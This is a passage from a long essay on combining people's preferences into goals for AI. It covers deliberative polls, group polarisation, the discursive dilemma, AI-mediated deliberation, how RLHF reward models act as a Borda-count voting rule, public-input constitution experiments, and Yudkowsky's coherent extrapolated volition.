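Some effects of the weekend did last. Just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about four in the control group. They also followed the campaign more closely and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. The researchers think the weekend got participants interested in politics, which then affected how they voted. That may be right, but it is odd that the weekend still affected votes a year later, when its effect on policy views had gone.

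Fishkin and his co-authors aren't troubled that participants returned to their old opinions. They say a consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and memories fade. This reasoning works well for a single decision, but less well for an AI that would act for decades on opinions the participants had dropped by the following summer.

Which opinions are the better guide depends on why participants dropped the ones they held in Dallas. If they forgot the arguments, their Dallas opinions may still be better. If they heard good replies to those arguments after going home, their later opinions are better. Researchers could learn more by reminding some participants of the arguments they heard in Dallas and checking whether they return to the opinions they held there.

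### When discussion drives groups apart

In Colorado, discussion had the opposite effect. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder talked to each other, as did people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that the same change appeared in participants' anonymous answers, so they weren't just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

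The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this *group polarisation* and gives two main reasons for it. A group that leans one way will mostly hear arguments for that side, and people who want their companions' approval adjust their views to match.

Both pressures should be weaker in a deliberative poll, where the groups are mixed, the briefing covers both sides, and people give their final answers in private. This fits what Luskin, Sood and colleagues found in *Deliberative Distortions?*, which examined 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls. The groups didn't routinely become more extreme or move towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. If anything, they moved very slightly towards the middle. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to the way they are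 set up.

The outcome of deliberation therefore depends heavily on who takes part. If an AI company asked its most enthusiastic users to deliberate about the future, or a campaign against AI asked its members, the results would probably be closer to those in Colorado than to those in Dallas.

List points out that polarised groups can still have a shared line. If half of a population ranks the futures Halt, Tools, Handover and the other half ranks them in reverse, every ranking fits a line with Tools in the middle. Majority voting will produce a three-way tie rather than a cycle, but the two halves may still be ready to fight over the outcome.

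### Consistent reasons or majority conclusions

Even people who agree completely on which questions should settle a dispute can have problems when they vote. Suppose three people must decide whether to proceed with a powerful AI system. They agree that they should proceed if AI can be controlled and the benefits are large, and not otherwise.

| | AI can be controlled | The benefits are large | Proceed |
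|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translator | Yes | No | No |
| Pensioner | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each person is consistent, but the group isn't, because it accepts both reasons for proceeding and that together they are sufficient, yet refuses to proceed. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which grew out of work by legal scholars on courts with several judges.

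Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, count everyone equally, and decide every statement in the same way, based only on people's judgements of that statement. When statements are connected as they are here, no such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

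The three people can resolve the dilemma by voting only on the reasons and deriving the decision from the results. They would then proceed, although two of the three think they shouldn't. Or they can vote only on whether to proceed. That respects the majority, but the group then has no agreed reasons for its decision.

A group can make one decision without agreeing on reasons, but an AI that has to act for the group in new situations needs agreed reasons much more. If someone invents a smaller system with equally large benefits that anybody could switch off, the AI can't tell just from the vote against the first system whether the group would object to this one. It could work out an answer from the group's reasons, but following those reasons has just led it to overrule two people out of three.

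Whoever chooses what to treat as a reason also gains power. Suppose a designer has the group vote on "AI can be controlled" and "proceed", then infers the group's view of the benefits from those votes. The group accepts the first and rejects the second, so the designer concludes that the group thinks the benefits are small, even though two of the three members think they are large.

Discussion could help if the translator persuaded the others about the benefits, or they persuaded her. But the people in this dilemma already had the shared understanding that Dryzek and List hoped for, so such understanding isn't enough by itself to resolve it.

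### A machine that drafts common ground

Deliberative polls are expensive, and each covers a few hundred people. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described an AI mediator in the journal *Science* that might make discussion cheaper. They called it the *Habermas Machine*, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement through free and equal argument. It works as follows:

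1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings to find the most promising draft.
5. Members criticise the chosen statement in writing, and the machine uses their criticisms to produce revised versions.

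The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers found a similar pattern in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

This early system used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so its results are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model could mediate. Participants exchanged written opinions through the system rather than talking to each other, and it didn't check their facts. Several of its makers have since examined, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, whether such systems could let many more people take part on equal terms without making the discussion shallower. They see promise but also unsolved problems.

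The machine still faces the difficulties of aggregation because it uses a voting rule, the Schulze method, to select a statement. A different rule could select a different statement from the same opinions.

The winning statement may also be too vague to be useful. Supporters of Halt, Tools and Handover could all endorse "AI should serve people and never harm them". The voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee similarly agreed on principles but disagreed about whether a Communist should be allowed to give a speech.

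Some people have much larger plans for tools like this. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, claim that the "will of humanity" can be sensed and used to align powerful systems. They define it as every person's considered judgements about all possible futures. In practice, they would record how far each person supports a large number of items, such as sentences about the future, and then estimate:

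how well a future suits a person = sum over all items of (person's support for the item × how well the future fits it)

This makes futures manageable, but scoring each item separately misses interactions, such as the one between having no work and having an income. Adding items for combinations would help, but someone would have to notice every combination that matters. Konya and colleagues call their definition an approximation and leave open how to combine different people's wills into one decision.

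In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud question the idea of sensing a collective will. They argue that the setting in which people make a decision shapes their preferences, so a tool that asks for preferences seldom just records them. A mediator that drafts a statement, invites comments and redrafts it is helping to create the agreement it reports. This is another case of constructed preferences, but here the group constructs its view together and a machine drafts the text.

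Revel and Pénigaud still see a use for these tools in exploring what people might agree on, but they object to using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions already made. That distinction seems sensible. Human moderators and pollsters also shape opinions, so influence alone isn't a reason to reject a machine mediator. But a company could run the same mediator in thousands of discussions at once, and a slight bias in its drafting would then push them all the same way.

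### What deliberations on AI have asked

Several groups have deliberated about AI, though mostly about how to govern it or how particular products should behave. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. Participants discussed where chatbots should get their information and how human they should seem. Most accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, and could behave like humans, as long as users knew.

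These answers are useful to a company that makes chatbots, but they don't show whether the participants wanted anyone to make chatbots, since asking how human a chatbot should seem assumes that there will be one.

Other exercises gave people more freedom. The campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI, in which eleven members of the British public followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their recommendations included an international body to govern AI. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians met over three weekends to write a citizens' view of AI in the European Union. Both panels discussed the general direction of policy, but neither asked its members to rank whole futures such as Halt, Tools and Handover.

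They were also very small. A random sample of 60 people can raise concerns that experts have missed, but even a view held by 60% of the group could easily be a minority view in the country.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and was holding workshops that September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The toolkit could include a survey in which participants rank a few contrasting futures before their discussion, after it, and a year later. Researchers could then check whether the combined rankings form a cycle, whether discussion brings individual rankings closer to fitting a shared line, and whether any change lasts.

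## How AI developers combine people's preferences now

Developers combine many people's preferences whenever they train a chatbot, usually without any deliberation. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers pool these choices and use them to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score.
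3. They train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the second step, developers usually assume that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

chance of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A has a 50% chance of being chosen if A and B have equal scores, and a 73% chance if A's score is one point higher. Developers then look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

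The formula suits a single person whose answers vary a little from day to day. But different raters also want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that the scores then describe a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but may not match any real person's. Fitting a reward model therefore aggregates preferences, even if developers think of it as statistics.

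### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made each choice. They proved that if developers pool unlimited comparisons without this information, and choose the pairs evenly, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

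Suppose a user asks whether governments should pause AI development. Answer A argues for a pause, B sets out both sides, and C declines to answer. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (argues for a pause) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B (sets out both sides) | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C (declines) | 0 | 40 | 40 |

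B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters rank A first. No set of scores can match the results of all three pairwise comparisons. The best-fitting scores give A a 42% chance of beating B, instead of the actual 60%, because every rater prefers B to C, which raises B's score.

If the raters had never seen C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Everyone prefers B to C, yet including C changes whether A or B wins. Arrow's theorem leads us to expect this failure of independence from points systems.

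### When the compromise is fair

Whether B should win depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. Both rows below fit the rankings in the example.

| | Scores from the 60 for A, B, C | Scores from the 40 for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority slightly prefers A to B | 100, 90, 0 | 0, 100, 50 | 60 | 94 |
| Majority strongly prefers A to B | 100, 10, 0 | 90, 100, 95 | 96 | 46 |

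The Borda count picks B in both cases, but B is a fair compromise only in the first, where the majority gives up little and the minority avoids an answer they dislike. In the second, most people lose something they care about so that the rest can avoid a minor annoyance.

Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and critics say this rewards bland answers. When a chatbot has to give millions of people a default answer to a political question, I think it is often reasonable to favour answers that nobody ranks last. This is harder to defend when someone has a serious need that others don't share.

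Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of such a need. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to students who need the money. However, the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

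Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average utility from different people's pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The standard method does get this ranking right if individual utilities are spread around the average in the same way for every answer. That condition fails for answers about Pell Grants, which matter a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others.

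Hidden context can also be the instructions that raters received. In one dataset, some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 4%, and one trained on both 25%. The researchers then trained a model to give each answer a range of scores, with wide ranges indicating disagreement in the data. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13% and lowered accuracy at recognising helpful answers by two percentage points.

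### Technical choices that change the winner

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model and treat the dissenting votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the aggregation rule to one that counts how many majority contests each answer wins. In the example, A beats both rivals and comes first, so taking majority votes first reverses the result.

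The result also depends on the choice of sample answers. Developers usually generate the answers with a language model, which may produce the same answer in many wordings. In the example, B wins only if versions of C make up more than a fifth of the sample. Otherwise A wins, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Developers would still have to decide which answers count as near-copies.

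Reward models can even break the Pareto principle. The Borda count respects unanimous preferences, but a real reward model can't store a separate score for every possible answer, so it relies on general features, which can produce wrong scores. For example, if a very simple reward model measured only length, and raters usually preferred longer answers, it would score a rambling answer above a short one that every rater preferred. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such failures can occur in more realistic models, though the proofs don't show how often.

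Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60 who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B. A would then win, but the rankings would falsely show that most people prefer no answer to a balanced one.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a chatbot could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably raters pick the answer they prefer. At β = 5, a rater who assigns a utility of 1 to one answer and 0 to the other picks the better one 99% of the time.

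If each rater makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. At β = 5, that is about 2.5, so even the best method could achieve as little as 40% of the highest possible average utility. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because mistakes contain information about how strongly people feel. People make more mistakes when they hardly care about the choice, so raters who never make any reveal only the order of their preferences.

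For large β, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee, even without the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if developers choose the two answers in a pair in certain correlated ways. A developer therefore can't rule out a large loss just by collecting more data of the same kind. These results concern the least favourable population, though, so they don't imply that today's chatbots give people only a small fraction of the utility they could.

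Collecting a little more information from each rater could help developers combine preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different kinds of rater and how common each kind is. Developers could then maximise average utility or use a rule that gives more weight to equality. How long a rater takes to answer may also indicate how strongly she feels.

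### Replacing the single score

*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't use a reward score. Developers train the chatbot against versions of itself to find a way of answering that no other would beat in a majority of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion stays at about β/2, the lowest possible for large β, with or without a limit on drift. In the example, the chatbot would always give answer A, because A beats both other answers. The method with the best worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't always produce the fairest compromise.

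When majorities cycle, the method chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the majorities. In the 23-voter example where three voting rules picked three different winners, it would choose Tools 64% of the time, Halt 27% and Handover 9%. Choosing at random is acceptable for a chatbot, which can give different answers in different conversations, but much harder to accept for the future, because everyone would have to live with the result of a single draw.

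Other proposals preserve the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and distinguish three aims: covering the range of views people hold, following whichever view a user specifies, and expressing each view in proportion to how many people hold it. They warn that a system can match a population's average while misrepresenting everyone. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall average of 50%.

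Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or adjust one model to each user. This works well for chatbots, because the nurse can get blunt answers while the translator gets gentle ones. It doesn't work for deciding whether AI should run the economy, because they both live in the same economy and the decision has to be the same for both.

### Asking the public for principles

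Developers can also ask people what rules an AI should follow. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and developers use those judgements to train the AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the public wrote the list.

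The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and proposed 1,127 of their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

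They then sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this formula protects minorities more than that description suggests. Suppose the first group contains 65% of participants, and 95% of them agree with a statement, but only 40% of the second group do. About 76% of all participants agree, yet the statement scores 0.38, below the cut-off of about 0.72. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

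The drawback of this protection is that the list leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. If applied to futures, the same method would probably keep "AI should be honest" and drop any statement that favoured Halt over Tools.

About half the concepts in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the lists.

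| Test | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every group | 2–3 points higher for every group |

The model trained on the public's list explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other declined to answer. But the first model refused more often to give political opinions, which probably explains why its answers matched Americans' views less closely. People who talked to both models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

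Public input therefore changed some behaviour without making the model less capable. It is less clear whether the model did what the public had asked. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed the list, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and people's preferences about those trade-offs are the least certain.

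### Public input at OpenAI

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of that agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec.

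Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, but the public's influence was advisory because OpenAI decided which changes to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because it could enable mass targeting. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI reported the changes to its Model Spec but did not compare its models' behaviour before and after them.

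A newer project tries to record people's reasons. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants in the earlier study had written or rated these criteria. Many of them conflict, so the researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

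The researchers tested the criteria by having 982 people rank new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The match with the crowd is better partly because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such exercises "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". But so far, these exercises have mostly been about what a chatbot should say.

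### From answers to futures

A reward model can score any text, so a developer could give it descriptions of Halt, Tools and Handover and get a complete, consistent ranking within seconds. That ranking would have the form of a collective goal, but it is unclear whether raters' choices between chatbot answers justify it.

There is a reasonable argument that raters' preferences between AI answers could help show what kind of future people want. Every reward model has to generalise from the answers raters compared to answers nobody has seen. If raters consistently favour honesty, caution and respect for people's own decisions, the model may learn something about those values, which also matter in larger choices. People can judge an answer they have just read with more confidence than a world they have never lived in. AI systems will also help create the future through very many small decisions,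 so preferences about their everyday conduct could affect how society develops.

But people can agree on how a chatbot should behave and still want different futures. One CoVal prompt was about whether universal basic income would help the US economy. The shorter list of criteria required evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides, a discussion of incentives to work, and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy. Someone who longs for a world without work and someone who dreads it could agree on all four criteria without settling which future to pursue.

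Raters' comparisons, like the questions at Meta's online forum, presuppose that chatbots exist, so a rater who wants Halt and one who wants Handover may pick the same answer every time.

People may also judge a single AI response differently from the same behavior at scale. A participant who likes one tailored political message may strongly object to a system that writes fifty million of them. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for not simply adopting participants' preferences, noting that participants had judged individual prompts and had not necessarily considered the wider effects on society.

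I think these objections rule out reading a ranking of futures from a reward model, but not using people's feedback to shape how AI systems behave. Developers could test whether chat preferences extend to futures by asking raters to compare detailed futures, then checking whether a reward model trained only on those raters' chat choices predicts their answers. Even if it did, people's answers about futures are unstable, and the model's predictions would have the same problem.

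Asking people about larger decisions would be more direct. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue for collective input at every stage of development, starting with whether to build an AI system for a given purpose at all. That would give the public a say before there is a chatbot to rate, though people who approved the same system could still want very different futures.

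## Whether preferences would converge if people knew more and thought longer

People may want different futures partly because they are badly informed or have hardly thought about the question. If so, an AI could avoid much of today's disagreement by following people's extrapolated preferences, the ones they would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. But this would produce a collective goal only if people's extrapolated preferences were more alike than their present ones.

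The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the starting instruction for a superintelligent AI. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of such systems.

### The diamond in the other box

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes, one of which contains it. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

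This case is easy because Fred would be almost the same person if he knew one more fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what sort of AI Fred would want. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yet some of his present wishes already apply to AI. He wouldn't want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

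The definition asks what people would want after four changes:

- *If we knew more.* This corrects factual mistakes, such as Fred's guess about the box.
- *If we thought faster.* With another week to think, someone might drop an elaborate plan for a simple one that works better.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but really hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. The extrapolation would leave out his wish to kill.
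- *If we had grown up farther together.* People shape one another's views, so the AI should model them developing in company.

Under further clauses, the AI should act only where the results converge and people's wishes support one another. People's own wishes also determine which of their desires count, and the AI can rewrite the whole procedure if people would want it to.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he calls ad hoc.

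| Measure | Meaning | How it might apply to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | After reflection, she is as likely to prefer Handover as Tools |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | She would regret whichever of the two she got |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to her now | She would need years of study before it made sense |

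A person's extrapolated wish is a short distance from her current one if she would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and a long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks friends should stay at short distances when they help each other, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering "for their own good". If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the other should accept that, though the AI could go to longer distances.

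### Strength, numbers and vetoes

Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense isn't a majority vote. It rises with the number of people who agree, and also with how strongly and clearly they hold the view. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but some invented numbers show how this could work:

60% of people × strength 1 × clarity 0.5 = 30

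10% of people × strength 5 × clarity 1 = 50

Any such formula has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide a way to do that. Knowing more facts about the world wouldn't determine how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This difference grows as the set of futures to avoid or reach gets narrower, because a narrow set takes less agreement to rule out but more to aim for. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken support for bringing something about faster than they weaken support for preventing it. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves have an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying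 the cheesecakes we have.

Under these rules, fairly modest agreement might be enough to rule out a Handover without a working off switch, because that excludes only a narrow range of futures. Ruling out all AI stronger than today's would take more agreement, because it excludes a huge range. Steering everyone into one particular version of Tools would take the most.

Where people's wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, gives an example in which people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent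 people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

Pizza is a convenient example because each person can have a different topping, whereas people have to share an economy. Waiting favors the supporters of Halt, since each year of it gives them more of what they want.

### Coherence as a question

The text of CEV allows for the possibility that people would still disagree in the end, though critics often take it to assume that everyone would agree. Yudkowsky treats "humanity didn't want anything coherent" as a possible result, and warns programmers not to force an answer by quietly computing something else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes his correction that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts that cohere. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote of combining "the possible reflective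 equilibria of the whole human species", in the plural.

He did expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses people would rather not have, and he thought extrapolation would reduce all of these. He also suggested that hatreds cancel out, as between Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, while goodwill adds up, as with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both wished everyone well. This makes some shared concern for people plausible, but people who wish each other well can still disagree about whether Tools or Handover would be better for them.

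He also did not think the result was guaranteed to be decent. He called it "a real possibility" that 80% of people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could only approve it or stop it.

Yudkowsky soon distanced himself from parts of the essay. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an earlier version of the wiki entry by Ruby, pedrochaves and colleagues, reports that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. According to the essay, he decided two days after writing the first version that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about coherence and influence from the procedure to the description, because requiring broad agreement at the start could make it too hard to replace a bad procedure with a better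 one. The rules about minorities and vetoes are therefore his first thoughts about a world governed by CEV, and he no longer considered them essential to the starting procedure.

His later account describes CEV as far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead. A note he added in 2023 goes further and says that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try". He was responding to a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of letting strongly held views count for more. People would bargain, and if they failed to agree, a randomly chosen person would decide everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the random choice is worth:

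(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

The other 99% would then do better to give the 1% nearly everything they asked for, in exchange for not being tortured.

### Agreement on means

In the essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in detail that, even in reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. The essay was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.

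Their question sets a stricter standard than a collective goal requires. If everyone converged on a mistaken view, an AI could still pursue it as their shared goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so in their view even small disagreements can lose much of it. Agreement far too rough to meet their standard might still be enough to choose between Halt and Tools.

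Most of their argument applies to both questions, though. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these goods help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what you want matters will both support a vaccine. Once their society has cured its diseases and ended poverty, it has to decide what to do with the rest of its resources, and the two will want different things. The one who values pleasure may want to engineer people to feel such bliss that they hardly want anything, which the other might see as a disaster.

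Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This pressure would weaken if people no longer needed each other's approval or trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have barely begun to reflect, so if their views are close now, that doesn't show that they would still be close after much more reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot on headings one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. Advanced technology would let people's views move further from where they started. Some people might stay much as they are while others altered their minds, and each could take advice from a differently trained AI.

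The comparison works only if nothing draws the walkers together. Two people who set off in different directions will still meet if both are looking for the same town, and the dispute is about whether reflection similarly leads people to the same conclusions.

Many societies have turned against slavery and accepted democracy, which a supporter of convergence could cite as evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several possible causes that wouldn't carry over to a world with advanced AI. Liberal values might have spread because the countries that held them won wars, or because they suit economies that depend on educated workers. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that oppressed groups drove much of this progress by speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

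### Facts, errors and better advice

The best reason to expect convergence is that many apparently moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The pensioner and her son agreed on the points for every AI future and disagreed only about the odds. If good evidence persuaded both that the chances were 50%, 30% and 20%, each would score "AI does most work" at 45 + 9 + 0 = 54. That is more than the 50 they give to people doing most of it, so they would agree.

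Learning facts can also destroy agreement. Everyone in Mongin's example wanted the bridge, but for opposite reasons, and one side would turn against it if they all learned how much it would really change. Better information removes disagreement caused by false beliefs but exposes disagreement those beliefs had hidden, and nobody knows which effect would be larger for AI.

Correcting errors in reasoning has a similar weakness, because people can correct the same error in different ways. Suppose three people start with the same circular preferences. Each prefers Halt to Tools, Tools to Handover, and Handover to Halt. When they notice the contradiction, each reverses a different one of the three judgements.

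| Judgement the person reverses | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Handover over Halt | Halt, Tools, Handover |
| Halt over Tools | Tools, Handover, Halt |
| Tools over Handover | Handover, Halt, Tools |

Each of them now has consistent preferences, but they no longer agree. Their new rankings are those of the Cautious, the Builders and the Distrustful, so a majority vote among them would reproduce the cycle that each had removed from their own preferences.

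Better advice might help people see which judgement to give up. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to reason about ethics better than any human, and to let a person run vast numbers of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely managing something their bodies weren't made for.

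However, good advice works only if people want it. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that after endless reflection she would decide to give the money to strangers, and buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find their fully reflective selves alien and ignore their advice. An AI that followed that advice regardless would pursue a goal that hardly anyone alive accepted.

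The deliberative polls are the closest thing to a test, but they give only limited support for convergence, since the changes of opinion in Dallas had largely faded within a year. Participants also deliberated for only a weekend, far less than Yudkowsky had in mind.

### If there is a right answer, and if there isn't

In his later account, Yudkowsky compares moral disagreement to a dispute between two physicists about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's answer built in, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence. The comparison works because an electron has a mass regardless of what the physicists think.

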